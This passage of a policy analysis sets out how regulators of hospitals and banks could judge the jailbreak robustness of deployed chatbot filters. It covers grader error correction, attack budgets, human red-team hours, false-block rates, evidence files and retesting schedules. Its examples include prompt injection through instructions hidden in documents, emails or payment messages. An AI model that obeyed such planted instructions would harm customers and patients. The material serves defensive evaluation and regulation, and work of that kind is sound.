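Automated graders make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the grader recognises as successful, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it recognises as failed. The observed success rate mixes correct and incorrect verdicts:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

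true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, an observed success rate of 3% corrects to 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 114 succeed, and the grader marks 102 of them as successes. It also wrongly marks 2% of the 9,886 failures, or 198, as successes. About two thirds of the 300 observed successes are therefore errors.

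The corrected figure depends heavily on the grader's specificity. At 0.99, the same observed rate would imply a true rate of 2.2%, and at 0.97 it would imply zero. To measure a specificity of about 0.98 to within one percentage point, people would have to grade roughly 750 failed attacks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the grader as well as the test. In one of its examples, about 200 human-graded answers narrow the range to ten percentage points, which is too wide for a bank trying to establish a rate of 1%. The formula also implies that when successful attacks are rare, people should spend most of their effort checking failed ones.

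Some graders are too inaccurate for the correction to help. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated graders with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task recognised 97% of the successful attacks, while three general language models recognised between 6% and 65%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. If they add up to 1.1, for instance, the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten.

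In the extreme case, a grader that never reports a success has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied graders of assistants that carry out transactions, concludes that a reported rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without human labels. The bank with 300 clean attempts should therefore have people read some of the transcripts and test the grader on known successes.

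A hospital can't assume that one check of the grader will remain valid. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders become less reliable when the attack, the model or the data changes. Repeated attempts also make a false report of success more likely, because each gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a grader that wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts would mark 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 tries at each, even if no attack had worked.

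### Can anyone compare two attack success rates?

The choice of grader alone can reverse a conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models. One kind ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when graded by a check that only looked for refusal phrases. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Many of the replies that the first check counted as successes only restated the request.

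The number of attempts matters as much. In the same study, one attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original rules. It trailed by 50 points after the researchers changed how many attempts each attack could make and how those attempts were organised. They didn't repeat the whole experiment to measure chance variation, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

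Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must refer to the same quantity, and each test must measure that quantity accurately. They criticise an earlier paper for comparing its own attack's 89% success rate with a rival's 31%. The earlier paper counted its own attack as successful if it selected a harmful answer from 392 tries, but allowed the rival only one try. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

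Accuracy can fail in less visible ways. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail against exactly half of all attacks. A grader that is right 80% of the time on each could still report attack success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The test requests may also not suit the purpose. The researchers looked at a published set of harmful requests and judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy it was supposed to break. A bank would have the same problem with a benchmark that treats every question about scams as harmful.

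A supervisor therefore can't rank two banks by attack success rate unless they tested comparable forbidden results with the same attack budget and with graders of known accuracy. Reporting success at several budgets, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, would help, because the supervisor could compare the banks at 10 attempts even if one stopped there and the other went on to 1,000. Statistical models can also separate the difficulty of test questions from the performance of the systems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), makes the case for using them in AI benchmarking. Comparing banks this way would probably require testing their systems on at least some of the same prompts.

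Comparisons within one firm are much easier. A hospital that uses the same attacks, budget and grader before and after an update can learn a good deal from the change in results, though it should still check that the grader is equally accurate on both versions.

### Hours of human testing

The number of attempts is a poor measure of a skilled tester's effort, because the tester may spend an hour thinking and then send three messages. Testers can instead record the time to the first success. If successes occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on λ of about 3/T, which is the rule of three applied to time. With no success in 400 tester-hours, the bound is 0.0075 per hour, or one success every 133 hours.

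That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at 0.0075 successes per hour, an attacker has a 26% chance of success in a 40-hour week (1 − e^(−0.3)). For Anthropic's test of more than 1,700 hours, the same method would give an upper limit of about 0.0018 full universal jailbreaks per hour.

The rate is unlikely to be constant, however, because attackers learn. If breaking the hospital's chatbot takes 50 hours of getting to know it, a 400-hour test split among forty testers, at ten hours each, will find nothing, while one person who spends all 400 hours may well succeed.

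Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose one in 20 can break the chatbot in about ten hours and the others never can. A team of ten testers chosen at random from this group has a 60% chance of including no one who can break it (0.95¹⁰). The hospital would then report 400 hours of testing without a successful attack, even though a skilled attacker could defeat the filter in about ten hours.

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert's attempts aren't independent when each builds on the last. If ten testers work separately for 40 hours each and all fail, the upper bound on a similar tester's chance of success in 40 hours is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), again 26%. This calculation doesn't assume a constant hourly success rate, but it gives no bound for someone who continues for 80 hours.

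A failed campaign is also weak evidence that a filter is strong unless the testers can break weak ones. If a team would break 90% of weak filters and 10% of strong ones, its failure is nine times as likely with a strong filter as with a weak one. If it would still break 90% of weak filters but also 85% of strong ones, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a strong filter. The hospital could estimate the team's ability by including a version of the chatbot with a known weakness, without telling the testers which version it is.

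When only some testers get past a filter, the hours worked by the others still count. Suppose three of ten testers succeed, after 5, 12 and 30 hours, and the other seven give up after 40 hours each. The successful testers averaged about 16 hours, but reporting only that figure would make the filter look much weaker than it is, because the whole team worked 327 hours, or 109 hours per success. Reporting only the 109 hours would hide the fact that one tester needed just five.

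### Error rates in daily use

Low error rates can still produce many errors when most users are harmless. Suppose the bank's assistant has a million conversations, 1,000 of which are attacks. If its filter misses 5% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless conversations, it will miss 50 attacks and block about 5,000 harmless conversations.

| | Conversations | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
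| Attacks | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Legitimate conversations | 999,000 | 4,995 | 994,005 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,945 | 994,055 |

The filter misses 50 attacks, and about 84% of the conversations it blocks are legitimate (4,995 of 5,945). If the bank automatically froze the account of everyone the filter blocked, about five in six frozen accounts would belong to innocent customers.

This is easy to miss in a laboratory test. In a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 legitimate conversations, the same filter would block 950 attacks and five legitimate conversations, so a vendor could truthfully say that more than 99% of blocked conversations were attacks. The bank should apply the two error rates to its own traffic. If only 100 of the million conversations were attacks, about 98% of the blocked ones would be legitimate.

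Reducing the false-block rate to 0.05% would cut wrongly blocked conversations to about 500. By the rule of three, the bank would need to test about 6,000 legitimate conversations without a wrongful block to show that it had reached that rate.

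## What evidence could a regulator reasonably ask a deployer to produce?

An attack success rate is of little use to a regulator who doesn't know which system the testers attacked, how hard they tried or what they counted as a success. A deployer could keep this information in an evidence file, a set of documents and test results that shows how robust its filter is. Most of the ten items proposed here extend something the FDA or the bank supervisors already recommend.

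Several kinds of evidence come from proposals for developers of the most powerful models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps, in which a developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and explains why all this is sufficient. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds on those steps to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Its hypothetical developer wants to prevent one kind of large-scale harm. A hospital has many smaller harms to prevent and many worried patients to serve, so its evidence also needs to include test results on how often the filter blocks legitimate requests.

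A deployer can't just submit the model developer's own assessment. In the US, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft, covers the developer's side of the problem. In comments on the project, the advocacy group CDT (2024) warned that developers' risk assessments and guardrails may not always apply to the products other firms build on their models.

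### Harms, attackers and the system under test

A regulator could first ask the deployer to list the harms that the filter must prevent, because testers can't count failures without that list. The UK AI Security Institute suggests turning each rule for users into a requirement for the safeguards. For a hospital chatbot, "Patients may not use the chatbot to set doses" would become "The chatbot must not give a patient a dose of a prescription drug, however the patient asks." Banks already have a basis for such a list in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which states that model development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose. The FDA recommends that device makers link each threat to a risk assessment and a test. If the hospital numbered its harms and listed the tests for each, the regulator could quickly spot any harm that nobody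 had tested for.

Some harms deserve more testing than others. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring how much a system adds to a user's ability to cause harm. By that measure, the bank should worry more about disclosing a customer's balance, which a fraudster can't easily find elsewhere, than about explaining a common scam. The measure is less useful for a patient with chest pain, who isn't trying to harm anyone but may believe bad advice.

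The threat model describes the people the filter has to withstand. The FDA already recommends one for medical devices and wants makers to state their assumptions, for example that an attacker controls the hospital's network. Clymer and colleagues specify an attacker who has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The bank could be equally specific about a fraudster who has a stolen password and five attempts before the account locks. The threat model should also include attackers who never open the chat window. The Systemic Risk Centre mentions a user who asks outright for the account numbers of a bank's top clients, but also an attacker who hides instructions in a document the AI reads. If the bank leaves someone out, such as a dishonest employee, it should give a reason.

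Third, a regulator could ask for a record of the exact configuration, including the versions of the filter and the foundation model, the blocking thresholds, the system prompt, and the tools and records the system can use. Another team should be able to rebuild the system from this record and repeat the test. Under SR 26-2, sound practice already includes documenting and justifying a bank's changes to a vendor's model. Since the foundation model may change, Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate advance notice and "version pinning", in which the developer keeps supplying one fixed version. A deployer with a weaker contract could run a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes, as Innolitics has also suggested.

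### The test results

The static test should have one part that the vendor can use to improve the filter and a held-out part that the vendor never sees. Bank validators already know this as out-of-sample testing. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports that the FDA accepts that static tests can provide a baseline for a device but notes that they are not meant to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions.

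The file should give the static results for each harm separately, because a hospital or bank that saw only the average could easily buy a filter that was weakest against the harms it most needed to block. In tests by Mariaccia and colleagues, NVIDIA's NeMo caught more than three quarters of the harmful prompts in ten of eleven categories, but only 27% in the other, expert advice.

The adaptive test extends the penetration tests and misuse cases that the FDA recommends for devices. The file should state the attack budget and report how many forbidden requests the testers got the system to fulfill at several points within that budget. Clymer and colleagues plot a curve for each human tester, showing the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent. A regulator could see from the curves whether the filter failed in the first hour or only after a week. The testers should have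 at least the access and resources of the attackers in the threat model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they do.

Account locks complicate the test because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the locks off and adding a time penalty whenever the live system would have banned the tester. A separate team sets the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get a new account. Suppose a tester obtains a balance after 22 hours, the live system would have locked the account six times, and a new account takes five hours to get. The bank would add 30 hours and record 52. Criminals can also buy stolen accounts, which testers can't lawfully do, so the penalty partly depends on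 expert judgement.

The deployer should report false blocks separately for everyday requests and for legitimate requests that resemble attacks. For the hospital, the second group would include messages from patients in crisis and parents asking about an overdose. For the bank, it would include messages from fraud victims who repeat a scammer's words, perhaps including a demand for a password. This reporting extends the FDA's proposed test of over-refusal. Bank guidance has no close equivalent, although a bank could treat false blocks as part of outcomes analysis. The hospital should also record where each message went, to show whether messages from suicidal patients reached a nurse.

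The grader itself needs to be tested, which would extend the FDA's proposal that graders be independent. Innolitics has described a method in which engineers and radiologists audit an automated grader against acceptance rates above 95%. A single agreement rate like this is not enough for attack tests. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, a grader that marks every attempt as a failure agrees with human graders 99% of the time but misses every successful attack. The file should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the number of transcripts that people read to measure each.

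### When the filter fails

Some attacks will probably get past the filter, so the file should describe what limits the damage. The FDA asks device makers for a "multi-patient harm view", which explains how a device would resist or respond to an attack that could harm many patients at once. The OCC's framework similarly covers containment and recovery. For a chatbot, the damage depends mainly on what records it can read, what actions it can take without a person's approval, and how quickly staff could notice a problem and switch the chatbot off.

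The next item lists the testers' findings, the fixes and the remaining risks. If a device maker postpones a fix, the FDA recommends estimating when the update will arrive and stating whether devices released in the meantime will receive it. The FDA also warns that a weakness that a penetration tester can exploit will probably become easier for attackers to exploit over the device's life. A deployer should therefore give each accepted risk an expiry date, after which a named manager has to fix it or accept it again.

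The monitoring plan sets out what the deployer will watch and what will make it act. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues keeps attacking its own system and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. It also commits to correcting the system within a set time, such as a month, after finding that risk is rising towards its limit. Without such a commitment, monitoring may produce reports that nobody acts on. Outsiders who find a bypass also need somewhere to report it. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published work on adapting vulnerability disclosure, the security industry's process for such reports, to AI safeguards.

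The table gives a poor version of each item.

| Item | Poor version | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | "Harmful or inappropriate content" | The firm's own rules, such as those on doses or transfers |
| Threat model | "Malicious users" | Outsiders who plant text; attackers' access and resources |
| Configuration | The product's name | Versions, thresholds, system prompt, permissions |
| Static test | One average score on a public benchmark | Results on unseen prompts and for each harm |
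| Adaptive test | "Two weeks of expert red-teaming, no critical findings" | Number of attempts, testers' access, meaning of "critical" |
| False blocks | A rate measured on small talk | Frightened patients and fraud victims |
| Grader | "An AI model reviewed all transcripts" | The model's error rates |
| Damage limits | "The filter prevents this" | What happens when it doesn't |
| Findings | "All major issues resolved" | Minor issues, retests, who accepted the remaining risk |
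| Monitoring | "We monitor continuously" | What would trigger a change, and how soon |

### Three tiers

A chatbot that only explains card fees doesn't need 400 hours of attack testing by experts. Under the OCC's framework, controls may vary with the consequences of failure. The FDA scales the security documents it asks for to a device's security risk. It assesses that risk separately because a device with little other software risk can still be a significant security risk. Neither agency has set amounts of attack testing for chatbots, so the tiers below, based on the consequences of failure and exposure to the public, are only illustrative.

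| Worst plausible result of a failure | Only staff can supply text | Customers, patients or outsiders can supply text |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to correct | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Serious but reversible | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Severe or irreversible | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |

Exposure depends on who can log in and whose text reaches the model. A staff tool that summarises customers' emails belongs in the right-hand column, because a customer could hide instructions in an email.

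| Part of the file | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms, threat model, configuration | One or two pages | Full description | Full description, with tests listed for every harm |
| Held-out static prompts | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Human attack testing | One day | 100 hours | 400 hours |
| Automated attempts per forbidden request | None | 10 | 100 |
| Sensitive legitimate requests | 50 | 200 | 400 |
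| Grading | People grade everything | People check a sample | Measured sensitivity and specificity |
| Damage limits, findings, monitoring | Short notes | Full description | Full description and a rehearsed shutdown |

At an assumed $150 an hour, the human attack testing would cost $15,000 in tier 2 and $60,000 in tier 3. A bank might try to save money by putting its assistant's card-fee answers in tier 1 and its transfers in tier 3. This is reasonable only if the two functions are separate systems. If they share a conversation, an attacker can ask about fees first and then get the assistant to make a transfer.

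### Two illustrative files

The hospital's symptom chatbot and the bank's assistant would both be in tier 3. All the details and figures in this table are invented.

| Item | Hospital chatbot | Bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Nine, including setting a dose, delaying emergency care and revealing another patient's record | Eight, including unrequested transfers and revealing a balance to a stranger |
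| Threat model | A patient who keeps rewording a request; a relative with the patient's password; an outsider who plants text in a document | A fraudster with a stolen password; an outsider who plants text in a payment message |
| Configuration | Filter version 4.2, threshold 0.6; model version fixed until June | Filter version 7.0, threshold 0.8; 14 days' notice of model changes |
| Static test, held-out part | 40 misses in 1,000 (4%) | 25 misses in 1,000 (2.5%) |
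| Human attack test, ten testers with 40 hours each | Two obtained a dose, after 9 and 31 hours | One obtained a balance, after 22 hours plus 30 penalty hours for account locks |
| Automated attack test | 2 of 40 forbidden requests obtained within 10 attempts, 6 within 100 | 1 of 50 within 10 attempts, 3 within 100 |
| False blocks, everyday requests | 6 in 3,000 (0.2%) | 9 in 3,000 (0.3%) |
| False blocks, sensitive requests | 24 in 400 (6%) | 20 in 400 (5%) |
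| Grader | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 99.2% | Bank records for transfers and balances; people for everything else |
| Damage limits | Access only to the logged-in patient's record; a nurse can suspend the service in five minutes | New payees can receive $500 a day from each customer; staff notice unusual payments within two days |
| Findings and remaining risk | Long conversations weaken the rule on doses; 20-message limit until a fix in 30 days | One planted message could affect many customers; risk accepted for 60 days |
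| Monitoring | 200 prompts every night; an investigation if misses double | The same, plus a review of every account with three refusals in a day |

The hospital doesn't limit how often a patient can ask, so the more relevant automated result is that testers got answers to 15% of forbidden requests within 100 attempts. The bank locks an account after five refusals, so its 2% within ten attempts is closer to what a fraudster with one account could achieve.

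If the hospital combined its everyday and sensitive requests, its false-block rate would be 30 in 3,400, or about 0.9%. That low rate could hide failures among patients in crisis. Suppose 100 of the sensitive messages came from such patients, and three of them received a standard refusal instead of being connected to a nurse. With only 100 messages, the true false-block rate for this group could be between about 0.6% and 8.5%. A regulator could reasonably insist that the hospital fix these refusals before launch, however good the rest of its evidence was.

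The bank's most serious problem is the risk that it has accepted for 60 days. Suppose the planted message could reach 2,000 customers. If each lost $500 a day for two days before the bank noticed, they would lose $2 million in total. Also limiting the assistant's total payments to new payees to $100,000 a day would cap their losses over those two days at $200,000. This wouldn't change the attack success rate, so a regulator who looked only at that rate would see no improvement.

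### Pass marks, firm-set thresholds and disclosure

A regulator could judge these files against a fixed pass mark, such as requiring that testers succeed with fewer than 1% of forbidden requests within 100 attempts. Firms would know what they had to achieve, and a small agency could check the result without much expertise. But the two files above cover different harms and attackers, so the same percentage would represent different levels of safety. A firm that failed could also pass the next time by hiring less capable testers, which would probably be cheaper than improving the filter. techUK (2024) reported that even the UK's institute, a specialist government tester, did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

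Pass marks work better for ordinary software controls that should never fail. For example, the regulator could require that no message bypass the filter and that no money move to a new payee without the customer's confirmation.

The firm could instead set its own threshold and defend it. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper chooses a maximum level of expected harm and argues that its system stays below it. SR 26-2 likewise refers to performance thresholds that a bank sets for its own models. Suppose the bank expects 200 fraudsters a year to attack its assistant, with five attempts each, and will tolerate at most one successful theft of a balance. Each fraudster can then have no more than a 0.5% chance of success, or about 0.1% per attempt if attempts are independent. To support a claim that the assistant meets this limit, the bank would need about 3,000 test attempts without a success.

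The estimate of 200 fraudsters is the weak point. If there are 2,000, the bank needs ten times as many clean attempts. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance states that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that current testing can measure how hard it is to get past safeguards, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. A firm could therefore choose whatever assumptions gave it a threshold it could easily meet. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* recommends that third parties review developers' risk thresholds and that the thresholds include specific, quantitative measures. A regulator could ask the same of deployers and require them to set the threshold before testing, so that they can't adjust it to fit the results.

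Under disclosure without a threshold, the firm would report its results in a standard format and the regulator would not set or approve a limit. This would avoid false precision and give regulators data they lack. The UK AI Security Institute has published a template of questions for developers, which a sector regulator could adapt. However, a firm could report very poor results and launch anyway.

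The best choice depends on the regulator's powers. The FDA has to decide whether a device may go on sale, so it needs a standard from the start. A threshold that the maker sets in advance and defends would fit its existing practice. The agency would still need to explain how makers should derive acceptance criteria, which Lenz complains it hasn't done, and a calculation like the bank's is one possibility. Bank supervisors could begin with disclosure, extending the questions about AI that Tolomia describes. After a few years of comparable files, they could more easily recognise an unusually lax threshold and could start asking banks to set and defend their own thresholds. Both regulators could apply fixed pass marks to the software controls immediately.

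### Will firms train to the test?

Once a regulator specifies what the file must contain, vendors will adjust their filters to do well on it. The held-out part of the static test gives some protection against this. If a filter catches 96% of the prompts its vendor has seen and 71% of similar prompts the vendor hasn't seen, the regulator should rely on the 71%.

Held-out prompts become a less reliable test with repeated use, even if they stay secret. Suppose the hospital tries 12 versions of its filter on the same 1,000 held-out prompts and keeps the one with the fewest misses. If all 12 have a true miss rate of 4% and their results vary independently, the best will show a miss rate of about 3% by luck. The hospital would then report an improvement that doesn't exist. It should use the visible prompts to choose a version and the held-out ones only for the final measurement. It should also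 replace any held-out prompt whose result it discusses with the vendor.

Someone other than the vendor has to keep the held-out prompts. Perhaps this could be one of the independent third parties that the FDA is considering for the role, according to Arnold & Porter. The UK's institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to techUK. Secrecy won't help much if the held-out prompts closely resemble the public ones, so their writers need to look for new types of attack.

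Adaptive tests are harder to train for because the attacker changes approach when the filter improves. If a vendor prepares by having skilled people attack its filter and then fixing what they find, it is doing what the regulator wants. But a vendor can also learn the patterns of one automated attack program and block those. If the hospital used the same program every year, a falling attack success rate might mean only that the filter had learned to recognise that program. Changing some of the attack methods in each round reduces this problem. Including human testers also helps, although a firm can still choose weak ones.

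The attack and false-block results also have to come from the same configuration. Otherwise, the hospital could test a strict setting against attackers and a lenient one on patients, and report two good results even if neither setting achieves both.

### What would be unreasonable to demand

No deployer can prove that its filter has no bypass. The FDA doesn't expect such proof for device security either, and accepts that no device "is, or can be, completely secure". *Safety Cases* (2024), a proposal for advanced AI systems, assumes that testers will miss some threats and asks developers to show a margin of safety. A deployer could adapt this idea by giving its testers more attempts or better access than it expects real attackers to have. The evidence would then cover attackers somewhat stronger than expected, but not every possible attacker.

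Requiring deployers to test every possible message would be equally impractical. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper suggests it may be "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency even doubts whether extensive testing on a representative sample is practical for generative AI medical devices, because the range of inputs and outputs may be too large. A regulator can still ask for thorough tests of the harms on the deployer's list, which is much shorter than the list of possible messages.

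A hospital or bank that rents a foundation model usually can't obtain its code or training data. The regulator could reasonably ask instead for the test results the vendor shares, the contract terms on notice of changes, and the results of the deployer's own tests of the finished system.

Requiring a full attack test before every update would do more harm than good. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. If each update had to wait for 400 hours of human testing, attackers could use a published jailbreak for weeks after a fix was ready. For a routine update, the deployer could repeat the quicker tests and the attacks that previously succeeded, and add the results to the file.

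## Who should run the tests, how often, and who should see the results?

The deployer should be responsible for the evidence, but it can't sensibly do all the testing itself. A hospital, for example, knows its own rules on doses but may not employ anyone who can jailbreak a chatbot. The developer of the foundation model has many people who can, but they don't know the hospital's rules.

### Dividing the work

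| Party | What it is best placed to test | What its results leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's own refusals, especially for large-scale harms | Whether the model keeps to a hospital's or bank's rules |
| Filter vendor | Miss and false-block rates for standard categories, at several thresholds | How the filter works with another model, prompt or set of tools |
| Deployer | The finished system against its own list of harms | Whether more skilled attackers would do better |
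| Independent tester | Adaptive attacks on the deployer's configuration; accuracy of the grader | How the system behaves after the next update |

If the hospital's chatbot is a medical device, its maker would test the finished product and the hospital would test whatever it changed locally. However, Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that although vendors should supply products that continue to work well, "that's not always happening".

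A vendor's result can be accurate and still mislead a deployer. Suppose a filter vendor reports that 2% of attacks typed into a chat window succeed. A bank installs the filter but also lets its assistant read the messages that accompany incoming payments, which the vendor never tested. If half of the attacks hidden in payment messages succeed, a fraudster will use those, so an average of the two success rates would understate the bank's risk.

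SR 26-2 leaves a bank responsible for a vendor's model even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies consider it sound practice to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to check over time that it remains accurate and suits the bank's purpose. A bank that can't get the development data can still measure how often the product fails. It would do all this voluntarily for the generative parts of its assistant.

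Under the guidance, the rigour of a validation matters more than the validators' place in the organisation, so a bank could use its own staff if they are skilled and independent enough. A bank that hires outsiders should oversee their work and combine it with its own risk management. Internal audit would generally check that the testing was rigorous, without repeating it. An outside firm that hopes for more business has a reason to be lenient with its client, so the bank's risk managers, rather than the team that wants to launch the assistant, should choose the firm.

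The FDA is considering a formal role for outsiders. WSGR reports that the agency mentions two existing programmes as possible models. In one, accredited laboratories test devices against recognised standards. In the other, the FDA qualifies measuring tools that many device makers can use. Neither programme currently covers tests of generative AI, and a laboratory used to fixed procedures would need different staff to run an adaptive attack test.

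### Sharing a test among small firms

A 400-hour attack test by human experts would cost about $60,000, which is a lot for a small bank or a rural clinic. Automated tests can cost far less, so expert hours are the main expense worth sharing.

If 40 small banks rent the same assistant, they could share one 400-hour test of the standard product for $1,500 per bank, and each could spend another $3,000 on 20 hours of testing for its own rules and settings. Each bank would then pay $4,500 instead of $60,000 for a separate 400-hour test. The group would spend $180,000 instead of $2.4 million, and the vendor would need to fix a serious flaw found in the shared test only once.

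The savings depend on how similar the 40 installations are. A bank that has connected its assistant to an unusual payment system would need many more than 20 hours. The banks should hire the tester themselves, because a vendor that pays for the test can choose an undemanding tester. Small banks could organise this through a trade association or with help from their state supervisors. Clinics could use the purchasing groups that many US hospitals and clinics already use.

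### A master file for foundation models

The FDA is considering a voluntary master file that would let a model developer inform the agency about its model in confidence. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compares it in MedTech Dive to a practice used for drugs, where a gel capsule maker tells the FDA how it makes the capsule without telling the drug company that buys it.

According to Hall Render, a file might describe the model's architecture, training data sources, supported uses and known failures, as well as its results on medical benchmarks and for different groups of patients. It might also cover safety guardrails, the developer's commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available. These last three items would be the most useful for judging a safety filter. One file could serve many device makers, so the FDA would not have to review the same information repeatedly.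 But the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and it could not contain results from attacks on a hospital chatbot that the model's developer had never seen.

The idea builds on an existing programme, whose rules appear in the FDA's *Device Master Files*. The FDA doesn't prescribe what a file contains, but it must be substantive and include information that the holder could reasonably regard as confidential. The holder authorises each client by letter to rely on the file, and can't withdraw that permission after the FDA has used the file and approved the client's product. The holder also needs to notify clients before changing its own product, since a change could leave a client selling a device that differs from the one the FDA approved. For a device built on a foundation model, this advance notice might be more useful than the file's contents.

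Developers may see little reason to take part. The discussion paper refers to their "limited incentive to disclose", according to Innolitics, and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A developer that updates its model every few weeks may not want to warn every medical client each time. It may also worry about leaks or about revealing that it has filed at all. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) advises companies considering the equivalent file for drugs that some information about those files is public.

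Recent experience with voluntary disclosure isn't encouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of developers' openness, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index added indicators and companies that year, so the fall doesn't reflect only a change in behaviour. Developers tended to publish risk evaluations, but often with too little detail about methods for anyone to reproduce them.

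Innolitics thinks helping customers through FDA review could give a developer a commercial advantage. That could happen if several developers compete for medical business, but a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere may not care. The FDA could create a stronger incentive by asking device makers for the information and refusing submissions that lack it. Device makers would then prefer developers that file it.

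### When to test again

The table applies to attack tests the FDA's idea of repeating benchmarks on a schedule and after changes.

| Event | What to repeat | Who will probably know first |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the foundation model | Static test, false blocks and past successful attacks; a full attack test if the model is substantially different | Model developer |
| New filter version or threshold | Static test, false blocks and past successful attacks | Filter vendor or deployer |
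| New system prompt or advice library | Tests for the harms that the change could affect | Deployer |
| New tool, data source or permission | A new adaptive test of that connection, and a check of the damage limits | Deployer |
| Newly reported kind of attack | A short test using that kind of attack | Researchers, vendors or other firms |
| A year since the last full test | Full attack test | Deployer |

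Testers need new attacks when an assistant gets a new tool, because the old attacks can't exploit it. If the bank lets its assistant change customers' addresses, a fraudster may use the assistant to get a customer's replacement card sent to a different address, and no earlier test would have covered that.

A yearly test keeps pace with new attack methods and catches gradual decline. Suppose the hospital accepts any update that raises the attack success rate by less than half a percentage point. Twelve monthly updates could raise the rate by almost six points without any update failing. The hospital should compare each version with the one in its last full test as well as with the previous version. Hall Render notes that the FDA is considering a similar approach, in which the assessment before sale would be the baseline for later changes.

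Device makers' current duties do not fully fit this schedule. Lenz explains that the FDA's quality system rules require verification after release when a maker changes the design, but generative AI can drift without any distinct change, so Lenz suggests the rules may need updating. The FDA is also considering how much control it should have over each kind of change. Arnold & Porter reports that the options range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

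### When the vendor changes the model

The deployer may not know that the model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that companies that host models may alter them to improve safety, reduce costs or change their infrastructure, often without notice. A bank can negotiate a fixed version, but it may then miss safety improvements, and it still needs some way to check that the vendor is keeping to the contract.

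Researchers have developed several ways for outsiders to detect that a model has changed. The most sensitive uses log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some hosts supply these figures to customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that repeatedly sending one token and requesting one token back can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. The figures vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the method uses a statistical test instead of looking for an exact match.

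A deployer without access to log probabilities can detect changes to a model by using "border inputs", for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. A small change to the model can noticeably shift how often each token appears. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that this method works about as well as those that use log probabilities, and costs one thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the model's output.

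*You've Changed* (2025) collects ordinary generated text at different times and tests whether measurable features of the writing have shifted. The paper suggests that developers share this work through community-run "observatories". Forty banks that rent the same model could easily share one, although the observatory wouldn't detect changes to an individual bank's filter or settings.

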